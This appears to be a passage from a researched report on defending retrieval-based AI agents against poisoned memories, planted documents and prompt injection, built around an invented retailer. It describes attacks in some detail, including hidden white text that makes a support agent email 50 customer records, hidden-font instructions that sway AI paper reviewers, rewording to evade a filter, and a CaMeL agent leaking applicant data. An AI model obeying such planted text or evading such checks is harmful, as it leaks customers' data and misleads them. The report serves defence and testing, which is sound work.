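An agent can save memories during every conversation, far too many for people to approve one by one. Faizan, in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, a proposal from the security company Forcepoint, would have software score each new memory before the agent stores it. The score depends on five signals:

- the source, with company wikis rated low risk, workplace chat medium and unknown web pages high
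- phrases meant to shape future behavior, such as "from now on" (30 points)
- a contact, supplier or web domain that the company has not met before (30 points)
- a contradiction with an existing memory (40 points)
- a sensitive subject, such as payment instructions (20 points)

The software can reject a risky memory, quarantine it, mark it as untrusted or ask the user to confirm it. If a customer told the retailer's agent, "From now on, refund me without photos", and an existing memory recorded that photos were necessary, the message would score at least 70. A false remark that a manager had once approved a late refund might score very low. The low rating for company wikis would also reduce the lamp article's score, even though the article contained a customer's text.

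Faizan includes a short demonstration program but no test results. The program's rules differ from the five signals. It gives 25 risk points to any memory the user hasn't confirmed, adds another 25 for words such as "support" or "contact", and blocks memories that reach 50. It would therefore block an unconfirmed note that a customer prefers contact by email. Faizan describes the program as a proof of concept, but this flaw shows how easily simple rules catch harmless text.

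Other researchers have measured this trade-off or allowed for it. *MemPoison* tuned the adjustable defences in its tests to keep 85% of harmless memories, accepting the loss of the rest. It also included a defence that rejects every new memory, to show that perfect protection is easy if usefulness doesn't matter. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* evaluates trust scores that fall as a memory ages, so that old, poorly trusted entries eventually disappear.

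Trust scores can also fail because of how the software uses them. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested a released memory system's default defence, which added each memory's trust score to its similarity score. Accuracy under attack was 31.7% with the defence and 30.0% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A stronger setting caused the opposite problem by excluding useful but untrusted memories along with the planted ones, and the agent declined to answer 96.2% of the questions. An untrusted memory lost 0.245 points. A trusted memory with a similarity of 0.5 earned 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225 points, so an untrusted one needed more than 0.225 + 0.245 = 0.47 points from similarity to beat it, but similarity could add at most 0.45.

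TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* argues that scoring makes poisoning harder, but that the agent still treats any false memory that gets through as true. This is a fair criticism of relying on scores alone, and it applies equally to every other check before indexing.

### What review costs

If 5,000 pages, tickets and files change in a large company each week and a reviewer spends four minutes on each, reviewing them all takes about 333 hours, which would occupy about eight people working 40 hours a week. If software ranks the changes by risk and people review only the riskiest tenth, the work takes about 33 hours, less than one full-time job. Actual review times would vary, because a corrected spelling takes less than four minutes to check and a long manual takes far more.

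How many harmful changes get through this triage depends on the ranking. The next table uses invented figures, assuming that 50 of the 5,000 changes are harmful and that reviewers recognise 80% of the harmful changes they read.

| What people review | Harmful changes they read | Harmful changes they stop | Harmful changes indexed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| The riskiest tenth, if it contains 60% of the harmful changes | 30 | 24 | 26 |
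| A random tenth | 5 | 4 | 46 |

Ranking edits by how suspicious they look is likely to miss ordinary-looking changes, such as a single altered digit or an edit from a trusted colleague. An attacker who learns which phrases raise the score can also avoid them. Ranking by possible harm seems safer, because an attacker can reword a passage more easily than change the subject of a page, such as refunds. A person would then review any edit to a page that can direct a payment or that the agent retrieves for many questions, however innocent the edit looked.

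False alarms can also fill the review queue. If a scanner flagged harmless text as often as Xu and colleagues' detector did, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms among the 5,000 changes, twice as many as the reviewers have time to check.

Checking a random sample of the remaining 4,500 changes would give reviewers some idea of what the ranking misses, but slowly. In the table's middle row, 20 of those changes are harmful, so a weekly sample of 50 would include a harmful one only about one week in five.

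Pages that nobody edits also need review. Checking 10,000 existing pages once a year would add about 192 pages a week, or 13 hours of work at the same pace.

### Can AI do the reviewing?

A language model could read all 5,000 changes, including hidden text that an editor would miss, but it may also follow what it reads.

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested 12 models as reviewers of papers from two machine-learning conferences. The researchers hid instructions in some papers by manipulating the fonts, so that human readers would not notice them. With Gemini models and GPT-4o-mini, the attack lifted 65% to 76% of low-scoring papers above the acceptance threshold. The GPT-5 family was much more resistant. An AI reviewer can therefore be vulnerable to the same hidden instructions it is supposed to catch.

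*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) found in preliminary experiments that having several models vote helps less when they come from the same family, because they tend to make the same mistakes. It is probably better to check content with a different model from the one that runs the agent. If a page gives 300 days where the correct figure is 30, no model can detect the error from that page alone, but it can detect a conflict if another page gives 30.

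The harm a manipulated AI reviewer can do depends on what it is allowed to do. If it can approve text, one hidden sentence may be enough to get a document into the index. The retailer could instead give it no tools and let it add items to the human queue but not remove them. A planted instruction might then stop the reviewer from flagging a document, but it could not cancel a warning from the PDF scanner or approve the lamp article on a steward's behalf.

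## What limits the damage when bad content is retrieved?

Some bad text will pass every check before indexing. The refund policy that gives 300 days instead of 30 would pass once its steward approved the mistake. Once bad text is indexed, the harm depends on what the agent can retrieve for a particular user, how the model weighs the retrieved passages, which actions the agent can take, and how quickly the company can undo them.

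### Permissions at the moment of search

An agent that searches with its own account may have access to far more than the person it is helping does. In *AGL-1*, a design for governing a company's AI systems, Sure (2026) recommends checking every search against the user's own permissions, and checking again when the agent uses a saved memory or a tool. The design is one researcher's proposal and includes no test results.

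Suppose the furniture retailer lets customers chat with the agent, and the agent retrieves the lamp article, with its hidden request for 50 customer records, while answering a customer's question. If the agent looks up records with its own account, it can get all 50. If it uses the customer's permissions instead, it can get only that customer's record, so the attacker gains almost nothing.

The check helps less when an employee is using the agent, because the employee is allowed to see all 50 records. It also doesn't stop a false refund period from reaching customers, because they are all allowed to read it.

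### Filtering the search results

Software can also inspect the passages before the model receives them. In September 2026, Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, described a filter with three layers:

- **Clustering.** A second embedding model encodes the passages again. The software sorts them into three groups by similarity and keeps the largest.
- **Overlap.** The software compares the question with each passage's first 20 tokens and discards a passage that nearly repeats the question, as PoisonedRAG's basic passages do.
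- **Consistency.** A language model answers the question from memory and then judges each passage separately. It drops passages that strongly contradict its answer, unless they show signs of a genuine update, and keeps any that it can't judge.

By default, TRIS runs the consistency check only when the other two checks disagree. The researchers tested TRIS against the PoisonedRAG attack on 100 questions from each of the three usual datasets. For each question, they planted five passages, retrieved 50, and used GPT-3.5 to write the answer.

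| Question set | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, TRIS | Correct under attack, no filter | Correct under attack, TRIS | Correct with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67% | 3% | 33% | 74% | 76% |
| HotpotQA | 87% | 14% | 13% | 58% | 74% |
| MS MARCO | 64% | 4% | 32% | 76% | 82% |

The clustering and overlap checks together took about 12 milliseconds per question. On Natural Questions, the overlap check alone cut the attack's success rate to 4%, so most of the benefit came from detecting passages that began with the question. An attacker can evade the overlap check by rewording the opening, which barely affected how often the search found the passage. With the clustering and overlap checks on, the reworded attack succeeded on 32% of Natural Questions. Adding the consistency check lowered this to 15% but took another 16 to 19 seconds per question.

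These results may not apply to a support desk. When the search returned only five passages, a common default, the attack succeeded 85% to 93% of the time despite the filter. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute this to clustering, which is unreliable with so few passages. TRIS also lets every passage through if its checks would remove them all, which could happen when all five are planted.

Help-centre articles often begin with a customer's question, so the overlap check might discard good ones. The consistency check would abstain on the retailer's return period, as it did on all ten questions the researchers asked about events after the model's training. Abstaining is the right way for the check to fail, but it means that last year's refund policy would probably pass all three layers.

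### Marking text and counting votes

The software can mark retrieved passages in the prompt as data. One method, spotlighting, puts markers around untrusted text or encodes it differently so that the model can tell it from the user's request. Google uses spotlighting in Chrome's AI agent, according to Parker's *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025). The method adds little overhead, but it addresses only commands in the passages, not false statements.

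Voting can limit the damage from false statements. Ordinarily, the model reads all the retrieved passages in one prompt, so a planted passage can discredit the others by calling them outdated. RobustRAG, a 2024 design, prevents this by having the model answer from each passage separately and then combining the answers.

Suppose a customer asks how long they have to return a lamp, and the search retrieves five passages. Each genuine passage gives 30 days, and each planted one gives 300.

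| Planted passages | Votes for 30 days | Votes for 300 days | Majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 30 days |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 30 days |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 300 days |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 300 days |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 300 days |

Three planted passages are enough to win the vote. Two can be enough if some genuine passages don't mention the return period. For example, if the agent retrieves two planted passages, one correct passage and two about delivery times, the planted answer of 300 days wins by two votes to one. The retailer could require three matching votes, and the agent would then give no answer in this example.

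Three forgotten copies of last year's refund policy would also win the vote. The survey by Xu and colleagues mentions RA-RAG, a design that weights sources by credibility. These weights could let the current refund policy outweigh any number of tickets, provided someone had rated the sources correctly.

RobustRAG can also prove that some answers will stay correct whatever the attacker writes, as long as the attacker plants no more than a set number of passages. Xu and colleagues report that it could do this for 69% to 71% of questions in a multiple-choice test, but only 31% to 38% in an open-ended one.

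The method takes a lot of computation because it needs a separate model call for each passage, which meant 31 to 36 calls per question in Bin Munir and colleagues' rerun. It can also miss answers that depend on two passages, such as when one page gives the return period and another gives an exception for sale items.

It is unclear how much this defense reduces accuracy. In their rerun, Bin Munir and colleagues tested a simplified version of RobustRAG on HotpotQA, whose questions often need two passages. With majority voting, it answered 5% of questions correctly in one test and 53% in a smaller test with the same setting. The researchers could not explain the gap.

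### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Developers usually test defences against prompt injection on a fixed list of known attacks. In the test of 12 defences mentioned earlier, published in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), the attackers could change their approach. Two of the 12 defences deal mainly with jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output.

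The researchers used programs that propose an attack, observe the result and try to improve the attack. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. The table shows results for some of the defences against injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text in the prompt by its source | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the retrieved text | Over 95% |
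| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected commands | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate model to detect injections | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect injections | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

Attacks from a fixed list succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign, but such low rates are weak evidence of safety.

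The attackers had plenty of computing power and, when attacking detectors, could see the confidence score after each attempt. A customer who sends the retailer a complaint has neither. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors still stop unsophisticated attempts, which made up most of what Google found on the public web. A detector is therefore worth having, but a high test score is not a good reason to give an agent more powerful tools.

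*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a June follow-up, tested ten defences against a weaker attacker, a program that could see only whether an attempt had worked and had a small number of tries. PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the adapted attacks succeeded.

Five defences had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks on that agent. Only Progent, which limits the tools the agent may call, remained effective against the adapted attacks.

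Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded far more often when users let the text decide what the agent should do, for example by asking it to do whatever a document required. This is a problem for the retailer, whose agent is meant to follow the wiki's procedures.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, a design Google DeepMind published in 2025, limits what an agent can do even if an attack goes undetected. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the design, which builds on an idea Willison proposed two years earlier. One language model, the planner, receives the user's request but no documents, and writes the steps of the task as a short program. Another model, the reader, extracts information from documents but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps the documents' text away from the planner.

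This separation is not enough by itself. Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob a document using the address in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can replace Bob's address with their own, and the agent will send the document to the attacker while still following its plan.

CaMeL labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe in *CaMeLoT*. Anything computed from a value inherits its labels. Before each tool call, a rule written in ordinary code checks the labels and allows or blocks the call.

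If an employee at the retailer asked such an agent to answer a customer's ticket about a broken lamp, the plan might look like this.

| Step | What happens | Source label on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the customer's email address | The software reads it from the order | Company record |
| Fetch the ticket | The software stores its text | Customer |
| Search the wiki for advice on broken lamps | The search returns the article with the hidden request | Wiki |
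| Draft a reply | The reader sees the hidden request but has no tools | Customer and wiki |
| Send the reply | A rule allows it because the address comes from a company record | |

The attack fails because no step fetches 50 customer records, and the reader can't add a step that does. The hidden text could still put an odd sentence in the reply.

The same restriction makes procedures harder to follow. In the simulated bank described earlier, the agent learns from a document that it must cancel a lost card instead of freezing it. CaMeL's planner never sees that document. The plan could include both options and select one based on the document, but only if the planner had identified both in advance. Otherwise, engineers would have to put the procedure in the planner's trusted instructions, and somebody would have to decide which wiki pages to trust in this way.

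#### The cost in completed tasks

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL on 16 simulated banking tasks, three times each, with GPT-5.2. Without attacks, CaMeL completed 32 of the 48 runs (67%) with its rules switched off and 18 (38%) with them on. Only one of 240 scored attack runs succeeded with the rules off, and none succeeded with them on. In this test, separating the planner from the reader provided nearly all the protection, and the rules caused the drop in completed tasks. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary agent, so it doesn't show CaMeL's full effect on task completion.

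*SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on a wider set of tasks. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own system. Both papers present competing systems, so their researchers may have put less effort into making CaMeL work well.

A company can let some refused tasks go ahead by asking a person to approve them, for example when an email address is unfamiliar. Willison warns that people who get too many requests start to approve everything. CaMeL can also waste work, because it checks a rule only when the plan reaches the tool call, possibly after many steps. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before it starts.

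#### When one protected agent instructs another

CaMeL protects a single agent, but the protection can fail when several agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with three connected agents, each with its own CaMeL. A coordinator could ask one agent to read a database and another to send messages. The user wanted to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and the researchers had planted an instruction in the database.

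The coordinator and the database agent followed their plans. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treated the whole request as coming from its user. The planner added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and never with the fix. Attacks rarely exploited the gap in the benchmark, but an attacker who knew about it could target it. The fix also reduced the number of tasks the agents completed, though by less with stronger models.

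#### Is anyone using it?

It is unclear whether any company runs CaMeL itself in a product as of late 2026, but Parker says it partly inspired Chrome's User Alignment Critic, a second model that can veto the agent's proposed actions. Google Cloud describes the critic as part of Chrome's auto browse feature.

Chrome's version is less strict than CaMeL's. Its planner reads web pages, which Parker acknowledges makes it vulnerable. The critic sees only a description of the proposed action, so a web page can't instruct it directly, but it is still a language model making a judgment, whereas CaMeL's rules are fixed code. Chrome does use fixed code for some risks. For example, it restricts model-written web addresses to known public ones, which should block leaks like the one in Atlassian's Rovo.

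#### Why a false fact still gets through

CaMeL controls where information can go and what it can trigger, but it doesn't check whether the information is true. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) tested a system that tracks information in a similar way. In one test, a user asked the agent to book a hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for a different one in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but repeated the planted recommendation when it quoted the reviews. This broke no rule, since users may read public reviews.

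The consequences could be worse at the retailer. Suppose a customer asks for a refund 200 days after delivery. The agent's plan is to look up the return period in the wiki, compare it with the time since delivery, and pay if the customer is within the period. If the wiki wrongly gives 300 days, the agent pays. Every step is in the plan, and the number is correctly labelled as coming from the wiki.

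The retailer could also put the 30-day limit in the refund tool's rule. The agent might still promise the refund, but the tool would not pay it. The retailer would then have to update the policy in two places whenever it changed.

### Tracing a wrong answer

Suppose a customer sends the retailer a chat in which the agent promised 300 days. If the system logged the passages in that prompt, an investigator has only five or ten to read. Asking the question again with each passage alone would work better than removing one passage at a time, because other copies of the mistake can keep the answer wrong after one is removed.

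A method from June 2026, TRACE, automates part of this search. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, measure how strongly each token in a passage affects the model:

influence(xᵢ) = ‖ ∇ₓᵢ log P(y | x₁, …, xₙ) ‖

Here xᵢ is the vector for one token, and y is a fixed phrase, "Yes, the answer is:". P is the probability that the model continues with that phrase after reading the tokens. The gradient, ∇, measures how much the logarithm of this probability would change if the token's vector changed slightly, and the bars denote its size.

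TRACE finds the five most influential tokens in each passage, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. It keeps the tokens that recur in several passages, joining neighbouring ones into phrases. In the retailer's case, the recurring phrase might be "300 days". TRACE then repeats the measurement with each recurring phrase in place of y, and raises an alarm if influential words recur again.

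Chen and colleagues designed TRACE to run before the model answers, but an investigator could also apply it to logged passages. They tested it on six small open models, using PoisonedRAG's three question sets and five planted passages per question. At its most sensitive setting, TRACE detected over 90% of poisoned passage sets for nearly every model and usually identified at least part of the attacker's answer. At a more balanced setting, it detected 88% on average and falsely flagged 13% of clean sets.

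That false-alarm rate is too high for routine blocking. If 10 of the retailer's 10,000 weekly questions retrieved poisoned passages, TRACE would catch about nine of them and raise about 1,300 false alarms. TRACE is more useful after a complaint, when someone already has reason to doubt an answer.

Even then, an alarm mainly shows that several passages push the model towards the same words. When the researchers chose 17 questions for which at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, the false-alarm rate rose to 39%. The method isn't designed to catch a single planted passage. It also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which companies that rent a closed model usually don't have.

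An older tool, RAGForensics, takes a wrong answer that someone has reported and asks a language model which passages caused it. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it detected 85% to 99% of poisoned sets and took 5 to 17 seconds per question, compared with 1 to 9 seconds for TRACE. RAGForensics may suit the retailer better because it works through ordinary prompts.

Tools for protecting or repairing the retrieval store are scarce. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 of the 64 papers on attacks deal mainly with text planted in the store, but only four of the 56 papers on defences deal mainly with protecting or repairing it.

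### Removing the text and its copies

Whoever leads the clean-up should first block the passage in the index, so that no more answers rely on it, and save a copy for the investigation. The original document needs correcting too, or the connector may copy the mistake back into the index that night. Correcting only the original can also fail. The Ask Astro chatbot, for example, kept text that had been deleted from its source.

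Other copies can be harder to find.

| Where the text may survive | How to look for it |
|---|---|
| Identical files in other folders | Compare their hashes |
| Pages that quote or reword it | Search the store using the bad passage as the query |
| Articles that an AI system drafted from it | Check each draft's list of sources, if the company kept one |
| Saved memories and replies in old tickets | Check the sessions in which the agent retrieved the passage |
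| Summaries that the software wrote during indexing | Delete them and generate new ones from the corrected documents |

To find hidden instructions, the team has to search the extracted text as well as the displayed page. Once it has corrected or removed the copies, it can rebuild the affected part of the index and ask the customer's question again in several wordings. If the agent still answers "300 days", a copy remains.

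### Finding what the agent did with it

The company also has to find earlier answers and actions that relied on the text. Sure recommends that every search record include the query, the user or agent who made it, the permission decision and its reason, and the identity and version of each source. The company can link these records to the tool-call log and list every session that retrieved the faulty version.

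Suppose the faulty refund policy was live for a week and, according to the logs, the system retrieved it in 400 conversations, 60 of which ended in a refund. If 48 of those 60 customers were within the real 30-day limit, only 12 refunds were wrong. The other 340 conversations also matter, because some of those customers may believe they have 300 days and may not have returned anything yet.

An agent may retrieve a passage without relying on it, so this list will include some harmless sessions. An agent built like CaMeL could shorten the list, since its labels show which sources contributed to each tool call. The list can also miss cases, because the search log won't show, for example, that an employee repeated the agent's answer to a customer by phone. Without any record of versions, the retailer would have to check every refund from that week by hand.

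## How can content and security teams share responsibility without leaving gaps?

After the furniture retailer finds its 300-day mistake, somebody has to decide whether to honour the promise to customers, whether to turn off the agent's refund tool, and when to let the agent read the corrected page again. No single team knows enough to make all three decisions, so the retailer needs to agree on who makes each one before a mistake happens.

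### Three ways to divide the work

In the simplest arrangement, the security team is responsible for everything about the agent, including the text it reads. This can let one team see the whole system and stop it if necessary. An analyst who saw the open wiki, the customer records and the email tool together might well have refused to allow the email tool. The arrangement could suit a small company whose agent searches thirty pages.

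Having security staff approve content changes usually fails because they can't judge the content. For example, an analyst who doesn't know the company's return period must either ask the finance department about every change, which is slow, or approve any page without an obvious attack in it. Editors may also check less carefully if they think the security team is checking for them.

Many companies already divide responsibility for security incidents between the CISO and other teams. *CISO Accountability Needs an Operating Model, Not a Liability Shield*, an Infosecurity Magazine article by the CISO of Fastly, a cloud company that sells security services, cites the company's own survey. The CISO is ultimately accountable for a breach at 73% of organisations, but IT operations staff help to manage incidents at 69%, so the CISO often answers for work that other people do.

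Alternatively, each team can keep its own controls, with nobody in charge overall. The people who know a subject then make the decisions about it and can fix mistakes quickly. This is probably good enough for an agent that only answers questions from public pages. The typical failure of this arrangement is the lamp attack, in which three teams each approved a reasonable permission and nobody considered the permissions together. ITWeb's *When AI starts making decisions, who is accountable?* describes a similar refund agent and warns that "each team can fulfil its brief while important decisions fall between them."

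The third arrangement leaves the controls where they are but makes one named person answerable for the whole agent. ITWeb recommends a business owner who understands the process and can approve the agent's purpose, limits and acceptable risks. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* adds that this person must be able to change the agent's work or suspend it. At the retailer, the head of customer support could do this job. At best, they would see the combination that was missing from the risk register and act on it. When the arrangement fails, it is typically because the owner has no time for the role, has never heard of prompt injection, and signs whatever the platform team sends.

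The third arrangement seems best for an agent that can pay refunds, because editors still judge the text and someone is also responsible for checking the whole. But the case for it rests mostly on opinion articles, and no study seems to compare the three arrangements.

### Does a clear owner help?

The most relevant evidence is a survey of 113 CISOs that IANS published in August 2026. Clear ownership of AI governance was more common among respondents who were optimistic about AI risk (74%) than among pessimists (40%). The published results don't show that clear ownership reduces incidents.

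Ownership was one of several differences between the groups. The optimists were also more likely to own the AI security budget (81% compared with 50%) and to have senior leaders with at least a fair understanding of AI risk (80% compared with 48%). All of these differences may just be signs of a well-run company. The sample is also small. If the two groups were equal in size, the margin of error on the 34-point ownership gap would be about 17 points either way.

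In Fastly's survey, half of the organisations classed as "AI-first" lacked clear accountability, compared with 23% of the others. The AI-first organisations were also more likely to say that their most recent incident directly exploited AI (44%, compared with 6%). But companies that use more AI have more of it to attack, which could explain most of that difference regardless of who is accountable.

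### The usual proposal, and what it leaves open

Even with a named owner, the teams have to divide the individual controls. A common proposal makes the business owner of a repository responsible for its content, and security and platform teams responsible for how the assistant accesses it. In NHIMG's *Who should own content quality*, the business owner decides which pages are authoritative, sets review dates, retires old material and names a deputy, while the platform team controls what the assistant can index and retrieve.

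This is consultancy guidance that no test supports, and NHIMG acknowledges that there is no universal standard. But the reasoning is sound, because access controls can't detect whether a policy is out of date. Following the guidance would also make the finance department clearly responsible for the 300-day mistake.

The proposal works less well for text that moves between repositories. The head of support may own the ticket archive but can't vouch for what customers write in it. When an employee pastes a complaint into the wiki, it passes to a different owner without either owner's approval.

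It also leaves open who decides whether the agent may act on a page's instructions, such as to issue a refund. NHIMG says that only the business owner can decide whether a repository should remain a trusted source. But an owner who approved the wiki for colleagues may not know that the agent has since been given an email tool.

Responsibility could fall to the wrong team under NHIMG's rule of thumb that whoever benefits from the content must keep it accurate. For example, the support desk benefits most from a clear refund policy but has no authority to set one.

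### A written agreement

A short agreement between the teams could settle most of these questions. The terms below are an example for the retailer, and the time limits are illustrative.

| Subject | Sample term | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted sources | The agent searches the refund policy, published help articles and the ticket archive. Adding anything else requires the agent owner's approval. | An engineer connects a whole drive, including the warehouse note |
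| Trust levels | The refund policy may direct a refund. Help articles may shape an answer. Tickets, and text pasted from them, are for reference only. | A customer's words gain authority by moving into the wiki |
| Time to remove a page | The platform team blocks a reported passage within four hours, including at weekends. The content team corrects the original within one working day. | Each team waits for the other |
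| Notice of changes | The platform team gives five working days' notice of a new source, tool or group of users. The content team gives notice before it moves a policy page or changes how staff write articles. | One team relies on a fact that another has changed |

The time limit for removal matters because the agent keeps using the page while people discuss it. If the agent retrieves the faulty refund policy in 400 conversations a week, spread evenly, a four-hour delay means about 10 more conversations that use the policy, and a three-day delay means about 170. For the same reason, any employee should be able to request a block without first proving that the page is wrong.

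Software needs to enforce the trust levels. If the search tool passes tickets and policies to the model without distinguishing them, the agreement has no effect on the agent's answers.

### A joint risk entry

The retailer's risk register had a row for each team's risk but no row for the combined risk. A joint entry describes a harm the agent could cause and lists every condition the harm depends on, regardless of which team controls each one.

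| Field | Entry for the support agent |
|---|---|
| Harm | Text on a wiki page makes the agent email customer records to a stranger |
| Conditions and who controls them | Customers' words can reach the wiki (content team). The agent can read any customer's record (security team). The agent can email any address (platform team). |
| Assumptions | Only staff use the agent. Staff would notice a malicious complaint before pasting it. |
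| What reopens the entry | A new source, tool, permission or group of users |
| Decision | Unacceptable until the platform team limits recipients and record searches |
| Who answers for it | Head of customer support |

The assumptions are probably the most useful part. Once someone writes down "staff would notice a malicious complaint," a security analyst can point out that staff can't see white text on a white background.

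### When to review again

An annual review would miss a combination that appears between reviews. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other security agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends testing how agents behave when their tools, models and access change. In one of its invented scenarios, an organisation uses an agent to sort support tickets and adds an outside company's scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges. An attacker takes over the component and eventually reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

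Reviewing every change would be excessive, but teams can use the properties in Meta's Rule of Two as a quick filter. Whoever proposes a change answers three questions: can outsiders' text reach the agent, can the agent read private data, and can it send or change anything? At the retailer, the first answer was yes from the start because staff paste complaints into the wiki. The second became yes in March, when the agent gained access to customer records, and the third in June, when it gained the email tool. The third yes would trigger a joint review before the tool launched. Letting customers chat with the agent wouldn't change any answer, but it should also trigger a review because it would make an assumption in the risk entry false.

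Content and security teams should also jointly review any new way for the agent to spend money, whatever the other answers are. A typo in a refund policy can cause the agent to lose money even without an attacker or a leak.

### Tests that end at an action

If the security team tests only the filter and the platform team tests only the email tool, both tests may pass while the lamp attack still works. A more informative test follows planted text all the way to an action, on a copy of the system with invented customers:

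1. A tester sends a complaint with hidden text that asks for 50 customer records.
2. An employee turns the complaint into a help article in the usual way.
3. The connector copies the article on its normal schedule.
4. Another employee asks the agent an ordinary question about a broken lamp.
5. The tester checks whether the records have arrived in an outside mailbox that the retailer controls.

The testers should record where the attack stopped, then continue from the next step. For instance, if the search didn't return the article, they can put it in the prompt by hand. Otherwise they would learn nothing about the email tool, and an attacker with better wording might get past the search. A second test could plant the 300-day policy and end at a refund request. This would check for ordinary mistakes as well as attacks.

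The company should also rehearse its response. ITWeb suggests walking through a failure before launch and asking who investigates, who authorises the remedy and who can suspend the agent. The retailer could rehearse a scenario in which a customer posts a screenshot of the 300-day promise on a Friday evening while the head of support is on a plane. The person named in the plan should switch off the refund tool on the test system, because their account may lack permission to do it.

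### A sample responsibility table

Companies often record how they divide responsibility in a RACI table, which lists who does each task (responsible), who answers for it (accountable), whom to consult and whom to inform. In the table for AI agents in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026), a "Context Guardian" curates the data and answers for it, consults the business owner and informs the CISO. Only informing the CISO is reasonable for routine edits to a help article, but it would be too little for a new source, because the CISO could hear about the source after the agent had begun to use it.

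The version below is for the retailer, where the agent owner is the head of customer support.

| Decision | Who decides | Who does the work | Who must supply facts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or retire a help article | Content team | Content team | Whoever reported the problem |
| Let a page direct refunds, or change such a page | Finance department | Content team | Platform team |
| Connect a new source | Agent owner | Platform team | Content and security teams |
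| Add a tool, permission or group of users | Agent owner | Platform team | Content and security teams |
| Accept the result of a planted-page test | Agent owner | Security team | Content and platform teams |
| Pause the agent or one of its tools | Agent owner, or any team's duty manager | Platform team | Nobody |
| Correct wrong refunds and promises | Finance department | Support staff | All three teams |

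The rows on sources and tools apply separation of duties, the rule that the person who requests a change may not approve it.

Suppose the platform team asks in June to add the email tool. Under the fourth row, the content team must first state whose words can reach the text the agent reads. It answers that customers' words can, because staff paste complaints into articles. The security team states that the agent can look up every record. The platform team has stated in its request that the agent will be able to email any address. The head of support now has all three facts on one page, and the security team can explain what a malicious customer could do under those conditions.

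The head of support should let the agent email only the address on the order it is handling, and search only the records of the customer whose message it is answering. The first limit alone would block the stranger's address, but an attacker who is also a customer could complain about a second lamp and receive the 50 records in the reply. With both limits, the hidden text might spoil a reply but couldn't make the agent send out anyone else's record.

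The wording of the questions matters a great deal, because if the form had only asked for objections, all three teams could honestly have said they had none. The table is less effective against the 300-day mistake. It sends the change to someone in finance who knows the correct figure, but that person could still skim the page and approve it.

Another way to check such a table is to start from a harm and look for the person responsible for it. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) takes this approach to AI agents in finance, where each agent can follow its own rules while the group produces an unlawful result. Its design traces every collective outcome to a particular capability and then to a named human role. The paper describes proving that no gaps remain as impractical and doesn't claim to do so.

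### Three published frameworks

Three papers from 2026 offer more complete designs. Two are only proposals, and the third has been partly tested.

Sure's AGL-1 divides the work of governing AI into seven areas, such as memory, policy enforcement and control of agents' actions. It recommends starting with a list of every AI system, each with a named business owner and technical owner. Its table of likely owners has no row for one of the seven areas, "knowledge integrity monitoring", which covers outdated and conflicting documents. A company that copied the table would still have to decide who looks after old pages. Several other areas have three or four possible owners each. Sure describes AGL-1 as a reference model and reports no tests.

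*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) is a companion method for deciding whether an agent is ready to use. Assessors score the agent from 0 to 4 on twelve subjects, including retrieval, authority and behavior when something fails. A score of 3 means software enforces the control, and 4 means the company can also prove it. High-risk subjects should reach at least 3 before launch. The method's "retrieval trust map" lists approved sources, their ranking and how fresh they must be, and could supply the first two terms of the retailer's agreement. The method also has testers add stale documents and poisoned memories.

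Sure recognises that an agent's identity, documents and tools can each be valid alone but dangerous together. But the CAGE-1 method is also untested. In one illustrative example, a payment agent scores 1 for tool safety without the method's controls and 4 with them, but these scores were not measured. Sure suggests trying the method on three to five agents.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a partly tested design. In many companies, the network, identity, device and data controls each approve an action separately, using only some of the relevant information. The design adds a fifth component that evaluates the agent's whole plan once and sets what the other four must enforce. This component can also consider the session's history. For example, after an agent reads a confidential document, it can be blocked from sending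 anything outside the company for the rest of the session.

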